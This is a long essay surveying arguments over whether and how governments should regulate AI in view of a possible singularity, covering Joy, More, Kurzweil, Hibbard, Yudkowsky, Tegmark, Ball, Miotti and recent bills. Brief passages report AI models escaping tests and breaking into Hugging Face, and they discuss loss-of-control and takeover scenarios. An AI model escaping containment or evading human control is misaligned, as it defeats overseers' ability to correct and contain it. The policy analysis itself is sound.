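Autonomous weapons are a closer comparison because they use AI. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, observed that every major military power except China had declined to endorse a campaign to ban them, and that China later said it supported banning only their use. He asked whether people would want their own side to observe a ban that its enemies ignored. Yet he also took comfort from the history of nuclear weapons, because most people around him in his childhood thought nuclear war was almost inevitable and it has not happened.

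States seem readier to give up a weapon when it has few other uses and they have alternatives. AI is much harder to give up, because the systems that might lead to the singularity also write software and help find drugs. The major powers have never abandoned anything so profitable because of a treaty. Restricting how people do valuable research has a better precedent. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, and the biotechnology industry developed under similar rules.

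### Joy, More and Kurzweil on relinquishment

Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, began the best-known dispute about relinquishment with a 2000 essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and because building them might require only knowledge, not rare materials or large factories. A small group or a single laboratory accident could then cause a catastrophe. He also feared that intelligent robots would replace humans.

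Joy considered two other responses. People could leave Earth, but most would have to stay behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. People could also build a defensive shield of tiny machines, but the shield could malfunction and attack living things. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", as Singularity Weblog quotes him. He accepted that inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks, which would reduce privacy somewhat, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics and report violations. Critics called him a Luddite.

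The philosopher Max More replied in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000). He thought that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He argued that if only responsible countries gave up the research, they would disarm themselves while dangerous people kept working. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, along with defences against them.

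Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy in October in *Promise + Peril*. He agreed with Joy about the dangers, and had helped draw Joy's attention to them, but rejected his remedy. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of miniaturisation in many industries, so no one could cancel it as a single project. Giving up such a broad field, he wrote, would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations, and would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

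The claim that regulation would drive development underground is more convincing for biology than for AI. Kurzweil was thinking partly of germs that someone could engineer in a college laboratory, but a data centre full of advanced chips is hard to hide.

Kurzweil did support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous designs instead of whole fields. For example, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed that researchers not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another design would require a machine to get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that its operators could stop it from multiplying. A comparable rule for AI might forbid systems that can copy themselves onto outside computers but allow most other research. Kurzweil also called for ethical guidelines, oversight by regulators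 and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

As More argued in his essay, a terrorist would ignore a narrow ban as readily as a broad one. Kurzweil (2003) told Congress in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* that such safeguards would probably prevent accidents but that a determined opponent could defeat them. The advantage of a narrow ban is that those who obey it give up little if others cheat.

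Kurzweil therefore relied on defences staying ahead of weapons. His test case was the computer virus, whose harm he estimated at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond much more vigorously to self-copying technologies that could kill. But programmers learned to control viruses by recovering from repeated attacks, which would be impossible if an attack killed everyone.

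### Kurzweil's views on particular rules

In his 2003 testimony, Kurzweil said that existing rules on foods, drugs and materials were enough for the nanotechnology of the time, such as tiny particles in plastics and textiles. He said reasonable safety rules were appropriate for genetically modified crops. He also wanted nanotechnology programmes to spend part of their budgets studying ethical, legal and social effects, as the Human Genome Project had done with 3 to 5 per cent of its budget.

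His main complaint was about medicine. He told Congress that "our balancing of risks is completely off", because one death in a trial could halt all gene therapy research, while the millions of people who needed new treatments had little political influence. He added that scientists developing defences against bioterrorism need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, but a bioterrorist does not.

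In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that technology had grown exponentially even with "extensive regulation in place", and that only a worldwide totalitarian state would stop it, according to Fight Aging!'s *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"*. The libertarian blogger who quoted him found this too passive, and argued that people have to fight for the freedom to do research. Kurzweil's claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint that regulation causes many deaths, because it is unclear how rules that have not slowed technology could do so. Both claims can be true if rules delay the use of particular inventions without changing the overall trend, but then the rules do not threaten Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity.

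In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed it. He thought the criterion was too vague to be practical. He also warned that those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not, which is a milder form of Vinge's argument. Finally, he made the harm argument, pointing to the tremendous benefits he thought AI could offer in medicine, education and renewable energy. He believed people could address the signers' safety concerns "in a more tailored way".

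A year later, in his 2024 article, Kurzweil was more favourable to government action. He still thought it very difficult to restrict any basic AI capability, and he expected military powers to have strong incentives to race for superintelligence. But he called it encouraging that the European Union had passed its AI Act and that 28 countries had pledged at a summit in Britain to prioritise safe AI. He expected early regulation to contain mistakes, and thought the key question was how quickly policymakers could learn. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him as saying that people should monitor AI, but that "just being against it is not sensible". In his March 2025 talk, he said that the risks were real and that people were taking them seriously.

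### The cost of delay

The argument that regulation is harmful is stronger if the singularity is expected to bring greater benefits. Max More called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and thought it indefensible to hold back technologies that might end them. Kurzweil now predicts that by 2032 medicine will add at least a year to people's life expectancy for every year that passes, so that they stop dying of old age. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* reports that he expects AI to test treatments on "simulated humans" by 2030. If he is right, a short delay could deny millions of people the chance of a much longer life.

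Judging whether to delay the singularity requires an estimate of how much danger the delay would remove, as well as of the benefits it would postpone. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that the singularity would end all deaths, and that a one-year pause would postpone it by exactly one year. The pause would then cause about 60 million deaths, or 0.75 per cent of humanity. Even counting only people now alive, it would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

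Max More thought relinquishment would remove none of the danger. He compared Bill Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. He thought Joy made relinquishment look like a good bet by ignoring its drawbacks and exaggerating its chances. In More's view, global relinquishment had almost no chance of success, and partial relinquishment would increase the danger. His argument that relinquishment is harmful therefore depends partly on his argument that it is futile. He added that he might not choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he also valued knowledge and progress. People who put survival first have no reason to accept that part of his argument.

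The assumption that a pause would delay cures by the same length of time is also doubtful. Doctors could keep using existing AI tools during a pause in training, and new treatments would still have to go through human trials. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* notes that most attempts to reverse ageing are at a very early stage. Sceptics interviewed for the article said that the large gains in life expectancy in the twentieth century came mainly from measures such as vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation, and that progress has since slowed in the longest-living countries.

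Some of Kurzweil's earlier figures were too high. In a passage quoted by TechNewsWorld, his 2005 book estimated that delaying treatments for heart disease led to a million American deaths a year. About 650,000 Americans died of heart disease in 2005, so even a perfect cure could not have saved a million. Sonia Arrison, who wrote the TechNewsWorld column, makes a better argument, based on incentives. Officials risk a scandal if they approve a drug that kills people, but they are seldom blamed when patients die waiting for a treatment.

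Caution can also save lives. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. The comparison with medicine is also limited because patients can decline a risky drug, but nobody could opt out of the effects of a hostile superintelligence.

### Accelerationism

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned the harm argument into a political programme in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI at all would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was a form of murder. He defined accelerationism as deliberately promoting technology to fulfil the "law of accelerating returns", Kurzweil's name for his theory of exponential progress. He also listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposed.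 But he did not estimate how many lives AI would save or compare that number with the number it might put at risk, so he did not answer the objection based on the calculation above.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon argues that life and civilisation tend to capture and use more and more energy, and that people should speed up this process through markets and technology. Early e/acc writings called the end point of this process the "technocapital singularity". Even if physics favours such growth, the result may not be good for people. The movement's more practical argument is that strict rules would concentrate control of AI in governments and a few large companies. This argument does not depend on a singularity, since it also applies to ordinary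 AI.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise AGI as a research field, still argues that the prospect of a singularity is a reason to speed up AI development. In Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he expected AGI by 2029 and superintelligence within months of it. He wants many independent groups to develop the technology. He thought a superintelligence might well become compassionate even if it began "kind of nasty", but admitted that he had tried to convince himself of this and not quite succeeded. His uncertainty is a reason for caution, because faster development leaves less time to find out whether he is right.

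### Arguments against AI rules in 2026

Unlike Goertzel, most recent opponents of AI rules rely on arguments that would apply without a singularity. Trump and Johnson appealed to competition with China and to national security. The technology analyst Ray Wang (2026) writes in *Tuesday's Tips* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, dismissed calls for a slowdown as "Doomerism". Zuckerberg said the industry needed no common plan, because each company could make its own products safe.

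Others doubt that the danger is real. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) compares fears about AI with failed prophecies such as the supposed Mayan prediction that the world would end in December 2012. Failed prophecies are a reason to distrust confident predictions of a date, but they are weak evidence about AI because they had nothing to do with how AI systems work.

*FP! Week In Review #41*, an issue of the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, accepts that superintelligence may come soon but objects to delaying it. It criticises "AI 2040", a plan by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others for the United States and China to postpone superintelligence until 2040. In the plan's scenario, the economy grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and by an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 per cent. The newsletter treats these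 figures as absurd and as discrediting the whole plan. But an agreement could still be worth making if the growth forecast is wrong, because the case for it does not depend on that forecast.

The objection that regulation is too costly also depends on which rule is proposed. Bill Gates, who wants compulsory safeguards and monitoring, told NBC News in September that they would add a small administrative cost without drastically slowing AI companies' work, according to Vesti.bg. If he is right, the objection carries little weight against such rules, though it would still apply to a long pause.

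## The argument that the singularity calls for regulation

Some people want governments to restrain AI research precisely because they expect a singularity. Their argument has four premises:

1. Superhuman AI may come soon.
2. It could cause irreversible harm, or give a few people lasting power over everyone else.
3. Developers will not prevent this unaided.
4. Government rules can reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

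If all four are true, governments should make such rules. But a person can expect superhuman AI soon and fear it greatly, yet believe that governments would only make matters worse. Yudkowsky held that view for years before he changed his mind.

### How soon superhuman AI may come

The best evidence that superhuman AI may come soon is AI's recent progress in mathematics and the growing share of AI research that it does. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams.

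Most forecasters expect a longer wait, but the experts' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply roughly a one-in-five chance that AI will outperform very good professionals at non-physical work by 2039. Even a modest chance of great harm can justify precautions. Rules also take a long time to prepare. The treaty banning chemical weapons took effect in 1997, 17 years after diplomats began formal work on it. If work on an AI treaty began in 2026 and took as long, the treaty would take effect in 2043.

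### Irreversible harm and concentrated power

People usually invent a technology, learn from the accidents and then write safety rules, as they did with fire and cars. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from late 2025, that this works only while society can survive its mistakes. He thinks hydrogen bombs are already too dangerous for this approach and superintelligence is far more so, because a hostile new species of machine might leave nobody alive, while a nuclear war might leave one American in a hundred.

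Tegmark's opponent, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI. Ball accepted that the laws of physics allow dangerous AI, but he put the chance that AI will take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. He said he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen. Tegmark put the chance that people would lose control of AI without regulation at more than 90 per cent.

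These figures estimate different risks, since people could lose control of AI and survive. Neither figure is well supported. Ball gave no calculation, while Tegmark cited one in which a popular method for controlling superintelligence failed 92 per cent of the time even in the most optimistic scenario, but developers might find a better method.

Whether a pause is justified depends heavily on which estimate is used. On the earlier assumptions about lives lost to delay, a one-year pause saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Ball's estimate of the whole danger is one seventy-fifth of that, so the pause would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed the danger entirely. If one loss of control in ten led to extinction, Tegmark's figure would imply a 9 per cent risk of extinction, and the pause would save lives overall if it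 removed more than a twelfth of that risk.

AI could concentrate power dangerously even if machines stay under human control. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, worried about machines that served their owners too well. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that corporations would build AI to seek profits and governments would build it to seek political and military power. He expected the most powerful AI to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" that only wealthy organisations could own, which was a good forecast.

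Ball fears concentrated power too, but he expects regulation to make it worse. He most fears a state in which a few people control the most powerful AI and a large underclass has almost no say. He argues that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least parts of one. A ban would therefore need an exemption for some approved group, which would then have a monopoly.

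Hibbard replies that elected governments have to answer to the public, while companies do not. This is true only where elections work, and even there voters might struggle to control an agency that owned the most powerful technology in the world. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a better reason for public oversight of AI than for public ownership.

### What developers will do unaided

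Several leaders of AI companies have said they want the industry to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for this in an essay and promised outside auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), Altman agreed within an hour and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Amodei also asked his competitors to open their systems to auditors, because one company's restraint does little if its rivals carry on. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. He may be right about their motives, since large firms can afford paperwork that would ruin small ones, but the danger could still be real.

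Voluntary safeguards are also easy to withdraw. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models, the highest risk rating in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company then disbanded the team responsible for such assessments.

Ball doubts that companies need a regulator to stop them from doing something catastrophic. He thinks that if a model seemed likely to overthrow the government, its maker would withhold it and call the authorities. Companies that cause physical harm through recklessness or gross negligence can already be sued.

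Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. He said the drug had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the FDA had kept it off the American market. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, because an outside examiner stopped a product that its maker considered safe.

Ball conceded that lawsuits are a poor protection against the worst accidents. If a pandemic did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a small part of their losses. After an extinction there would be nobody to sue. His point about companies holding back dangerous models covers only their release, but models can do harm before then. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

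### Hibbard's dispute with the Singularity Institute

People who all expected a singularity disagreed early on about whether government rules would reduce the danger. The Singularity Institute had set out its view in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length text on how to build a benevolent machine. Its table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. Yudkowsky expected that if Congress tried to regulate AI, the final rules would be "completely unworkable".

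Yudkowsky opposed delay partly because he worried that a ban would give rogue states and fringe groups the lead. He also argued that faster computers make it easier to build an AI, but not to make it friendly. The longer the world waited, the less skill an AI project would need, until "any good hacker" might manage it. He wanted capable people to succeed before then, and he thought friendly AI would help humanity deal with other dangers, such as nanotechnology.

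Yudkowsky warned that people who find every risk of extinction unacceptable may choose badly. Instead of a plan that carries a 20 per cent risk, they may prefer one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. The second plan seems safer, but its total risk is 85.5 per cent. Yudkowsky made up these numbers, however, and they don't show that regulation resembles the worse plan.

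Yudkowsky considered the researchers themselves a safeguard, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest people, who were the most likely to make AI friendly. In his May 2003 critique, Hibbard called this a fundamental error. He wrote that trusting individuals' good intentions had proved dangerous throughout history, and that researchers would work for organisations with their own aims. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, supported by a broad political movement. He modelled this proposal on the laws that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

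The argument continued for three weeks on a mailing list, under the heading *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* ("SIAI" was the Institute's abbreviation). Yudkowsky (2003) replied that Hibbard had misunderstood the problem. He argued that nobody yet knew how to give a machine any set of values reliably, so people who fought over which values to choose were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He denied that government inspectors could tell from a design whether it was safe, and said that even he could not write guidelines that would protect a project whose researchers lacked a deep understanding of the subject. Later that month he added that Congress was dangerous because it was incapable of "understanding how little it knows".

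He also challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. Hibbard (2003) answered on 29 May with a draft that would apply to any machine that could learn and perform more than perhaps 10^15 operations per second, 25 times the speed of a leading supercomputer of the day. The draft would allow such a machine only one initial goal, human happiness, which the machine would recognise from faces, voices and body language.

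Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project like the wartime Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under the looser one, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove they were complying. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

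Yudkowsky objected that a machine with the goal of seeing signs of happiness could drug everyone, or replace humanity with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to do either. Hibbard replied that any truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness involves family, freedom and useful work. This reply is weak because a machine can understand what its designers meant and still pursue what they rewarded.

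This objection does not apply to the enforcement plan, since a government could license projects and certify chips without prescribing a goal. The plan's weakness is its fixed limits, which a regulator would have to keep revising. A single chip in an AI data centre can now exceed Hibbard's limit for a whole machine, and an ordinary smartphone exceeds the limit he suggested for uncertified chips.

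Large organisations with commercial aims built the leading systems, as Hibbard expected. Huge amounts of computing power allowed them to do it without understanding much of what goes on inside, which Yudkowsky had warned about.

### The Singularity Summits of 2006 and 2007

Hibbard (2006) returned to the subject just before the first Singularity Summit. *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines. The programme included people who wanted to go ahead with the new technologies and one speaker, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted to prohibit them altogether. Hibbard thought prohibition would be shameful, because the technologies could give everyone a much better life.

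In *A question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) also asked whether the Institute intended to build AI first and let it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone could enforce a friendly design without a government. This was a good question, because a safe design doesn't protect people from developers who ignore it.

Hibbard had named Hughes as the obvious person to speak for regulation, and Hughes spoke at the 2007 summit. He proposed "licensing superpowers" according to how dangerous they are. He argued that people need a licence to drive a car, so they should need one for an equally dangerous mind or expert system. He also argued that only governments should own nuclear weapons, so perhaps only governments should own the most powerful AI. He thought some technologies might need to be banned, and doubted that it is always "better to be dead than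 to delay the Singularity".

He meant the licences to cover enhanced people as well as machines. Such a scheme could apply to all of Vinge's routes to a superhuman mind, whereas a law about computers would not cover a person whose abilities came from biology.

Hughes also wanted international monitoring for machine minds that might evolve on the internet or escape onto it. He pointed to the Storm Worm, a network of up to two million infected computers that attacked researchers who tried to examine it. Governments could build on a 1996 agreement among 40 countries to control exports of supercomputers and some kinds of software. But the monitors would probably need powerful AI of their own, and Hughes, who compared the people using it to a soldier trying to steer an elephant on a battlefield, was unsure that they could control it.

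### How speed affects regulation

Goertzel thought that Hibbard and the Institute disagreed mainly because they imagined different transitions. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes, Goertzel distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which one AI system improves itself rapidly after a radical insight, from a "soft takeoff", in which people approach true AI gradually. A soft takeoff gives governments and outside reviewers time to act, but a hard one may not. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

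Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because even a very intelligent machine would need long experience to become wise. In the meantime, he expected clever machines to frighten the public and politicians to respond. He thought rules introduced in 2003, when nobody was close to building such a machine, would do more harm than good. Yudkowsky was concerned only with AI that could improve itself rapidly. If AI turned out to be a slower kind that inspectors could understand, he said he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

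A fast transition could be a reason to write rules in advance, because rules written in response to it would come too late. Suppose a government needs three years after the first warning to put an enforceable law in place. If the transition lasts ten years from that warning, the law will be in force for the last seven. If it lasts one year, the law will take effect two years after the transition ends.

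Rules could also change the speed of the transition. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen helped write a July 2026 plan to slow the race to superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting the development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Kokotajlo said the delay would give society time to prepare and solve more of the problems. Their proposal would help create the slow transition in which other rules could work, but governments would have to adopt it before a fast transition began.

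Events have so far looked more like Hibbard's forecast. AI has improved in public over several years, giving governments time to act, and many people have become alarmed. Hibbard also predicted that governments would not allow unregulated AI, just as they would not allow unregulated nuclear power, but the American scheme for testing new models is still officially voluntary.

### Yudkowsky's change of position

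By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted far stricter rules than Hibbard had proposed. In an essay for *TIME* that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. "Shut down all the large GPU clusters," he wrote, as quoted by Futurism, meaning the data centres that train the most powerful AI. He wanted governments to track every GPU sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

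Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, again argued for an international halt to advanced AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) repeated the call for immediate action.

A comparison of Yudkowsky's early texts with the 2023 essay shows which of his beliefs changed.

| Question | 2001 to 2003 | 2023 |
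|---|---|---|
| Is AI dangerous if its makers don't understand it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it matter which country or company controls it? | No, because a badly made AI will obey nobody | No, for the same reason |
| Are the leading developers likely to make it safe? | Yes, because they will be the brightest researchers | No |
| How long will it take to solve the safety problem? | He gave no date, but was working on a solution | Perhaps 30 years or more |
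| Would delay help? | No, because computing power will keep growing and make AI easier to build | Yes, if governments limit computing power and keep lowering the limit |
| Can people stop the technology? | No, any solution must "move forward" | Yes, though it would be extremely hard |

He had therefore feared AI from the start, and later lost confidence in the people building it. In 2023 he still thought that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, but that this would take preparation, new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from today's "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers".

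His view of politics changed more slowly. In a 2008 essay he considered laws that might require researchers to report how they planned to keep AI friendly, but he thought it would be vastly easier to raise $100 million for research than to achieve global political change. In 2023 he wrote that he felt "a tiny flash of hope" because ordinary people hearing about the danger for the first time tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such a machine.

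Yudkowsky could support a halt and still distrust officials' technical judgement. The inspectors Hibbard proposed would have had to decide whether a design was safe, which Yudkowsky thought impossible, but inspectors enforcing a halt need only find large clusters of chips and switch them off. Yudkowsky's earlier fear that a ban would favour fringe groups is also less justified when the leading systems need data centres that few groups can afford.

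### Miotti's case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a ban, but a narrower one. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written in September 2026 just after Coxon's resignation, he proposes prohibiting superintelligence and leaving other AI alone. By superintelligence he means swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. Each country would pass its own ban, and a coalition would use deterrence and its hold over the chip supply to stop anyone else from building it. He does not want a global regulator. A second essay that month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

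*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, written in June for Persuasion, argues for a ban rather than safety standards. Engineers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, and they don't know how the results work. The article cites Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside the models. It argues that no technical solution is in sight and that, even if someone found one, another company could ignore it. It also argues that a ban is enforceable now but may not be in a few years, when chips and algorithms have improved.

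Miotti says that merely slowing the work down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, but this is too strong. Kokotajlo's extra years would help if researchers used them to learn how to control superintelligence. They would be useless only if the problem couldn't be solved in that time, and nobody knows whether it could.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that every government could in principle agree to a ban, because no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. This argument holds if every government believes that nobody can control the technology, but a government that expected to control its own superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse.

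In July Persuasion published a reply to Miotti's June article, which accuses campaigners like him of misrepresenting the technology. It makes three objections:

- Intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than like height, so it makes little sense to say that machines will exceed people. A program that passes a bar exam is not thereby a competent lawyer.
- Self-improvement is nothing new. Programs have long translated instructions into other programs, and giving a computer orders in English is the latest step. Nearly all processes also reach a point where they stop improving.
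- It is preposterous to think that machines will spontaneously develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

The objection about measurement is a problem for anyone writing a legal definition, but it doesn't remove the danger. One army can defeat another even if no single number measures military strength. Similarly, AI could overpower people if it were better at enough of the things that matter in a conflict.

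The comparison with older programs overlooks that an AI system doing research chooses what to try, whereas a translation program carries out a plan a person made. Ball made a related comparison in his debate with Tegmark, saying that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers without causing a runaway process. Tegmark answered that people had always been part of those loops and had limited their speed. The reply is presumably right that self-improvement will stop somewhere, but it gives no reason to think this will happen near the human level.

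A machine need not invent its own goals to be dangerous. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker kills people as a side effect of doing what its designers asked. A stronger part of the reply is that AI could also save humanity, for instance by designing vaccines against new viruses. Miotti's ban would allow AI that can do this without being superintelligent, but if only a superintelligence could do it, the ban would block that protection.

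Despite these objections, the reply also recommends that independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. A person can therefore reject the idea of a runaway singularity and still support fairly strict regulation.

### Tegmark and Ball on approval before release

Ball takes superhuman AI seriously but thinks a ban would be premature. In the 2025 debate, he expected that by about 2030 a system would have solved most outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up AI research and become a better lawyer and programmer than any human. He did not think this would make it dangerous, but he feared that a law against superintelligence would prohibit it anyway, because legislators could not separate harmful systems from useful ones. Both sides could cite events from 2026. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and nobody came to harm, but other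 models broke out of a test.

Tegmark supported a prohibition but said that the law need not mention superintelligence. He proposed an equivalent of the FDA for AI. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to convince independent experts that the system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. Controllable tools would pass, but a superintelligence would not until someone learned to control it. Ball pointed out that this is in practice a licensing system.

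Tegmark's model for regulation was nuclear power. He said a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it can build a reactor. If each of the world's more than 400 reactors only just met that standard, there would be a meltdown about every 25 years. People might accept that rate for reactors, but a regulator would need a much stricter limit for an accident that nobody survived. No one yet knows how to calculate such a risk for AI.

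Ball made the same complaint by comparing AI with aviation. Aviation regulators check that turbine blades and other parts meet standards that engineers have developed through experience. They do not ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. General-purpose AI has no comparable standards, and he thought officials who wrote them too early would get them wrong.

Ball also expected the regulator's job to grow. He thought an agency that began by asking whether a model might take over the world would soon face demands to block models that threatened people's jobs, and that established industries would use it against their competitors. He would not worry about the results if the Supreme Court had to vote only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would still oppose the law. Tegmark agreed that an agency could go wrong in this way, but saw that risk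 as a reason to keep the agency's list of standards short.

Another drawback of regulation is that rules outlast the assumptions behind them. Ball's example was the FDA, which expects companies to test drugs on large groups of patients. He argued that this suits the old idea of a disease as one thing that affects everyone alike, but not treatments designed for a single person's cancer. When Tegmark asked whether he would close the agency, Ball said it needed deep reform.

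Ball preferred to regulate the points where AI could do physical harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check every order for the DNA of dangerous viruses, whichever AI model had helped to design it. This might stop a terrorist without restricting the model. It would do much less against a superintelligence that could look for a way to do harm that nobody had thought to guard against.

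Ball expected general standards for AI models to develop over a decade or more, through experience, lawsuits and voluntary agreements. Tegmark asked whether superintelligence might arrive first, and Ball answered "Maybe." Ball's approach is reasonable if the early failures are small enough to learn from, but Tegmark rejects that assumption.

Tegmark and Ball disagreed less about practical proposals than about how great the danger is. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a new system would not overthrow the government. Ball said he was open, depending on the details, to guarantees from companies about how their models perform in tests. Their main remaining disagreement was over the burden of proof. Tegmark wants companies to show that a system is safe before they release it, while Ball wants advocates of regulation to show that the danger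 justifies the drawbacks.

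## How laws and proposals define what they would restrict

The main laws and proposals on advanced AI cover superintelligence, AI that escapes human control, AI that improves itself, and things an inspector can measure, such as computing power. None of them uses "singularity" as a legal term. A law has to specify what people may build or do, and the singularity is an event.

In the United States, "superintelligence" now has two official uses, so readers of American documents have to check whether it means a mind far beyond human ability or simply AI. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is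 now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Proposals on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is a petition with more than 71,000 signatures and no legal force. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This standard is close to Good's, and present AI does not meet it.

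The two conditions for lifting the ban are less precise than the definition. The signers did not specify what share of scientists counts as a consensus, or whether an opinion poll would be enough to show public support. If Ball is right that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least parts of one, a strict ban could block the research needed to lift it.

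In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill counts a system as artificial superintelligence only if it can, or could easily be modified to, do three things: pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, and potentially change its own functions in ways that could escape human control.

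The bill would make developers submit any AI trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying it, but it would not ban superintelligence. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would use the bill's definition of superintelligence to know what to watch for, while the count of operations would determine which developers must comply. BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

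A bill can also name a technology in order to promote it. One American defence bill, summarised by BillTrack50, would create a committee on artificial general intelligence whose tasks include planning how the military should adopt the technology.

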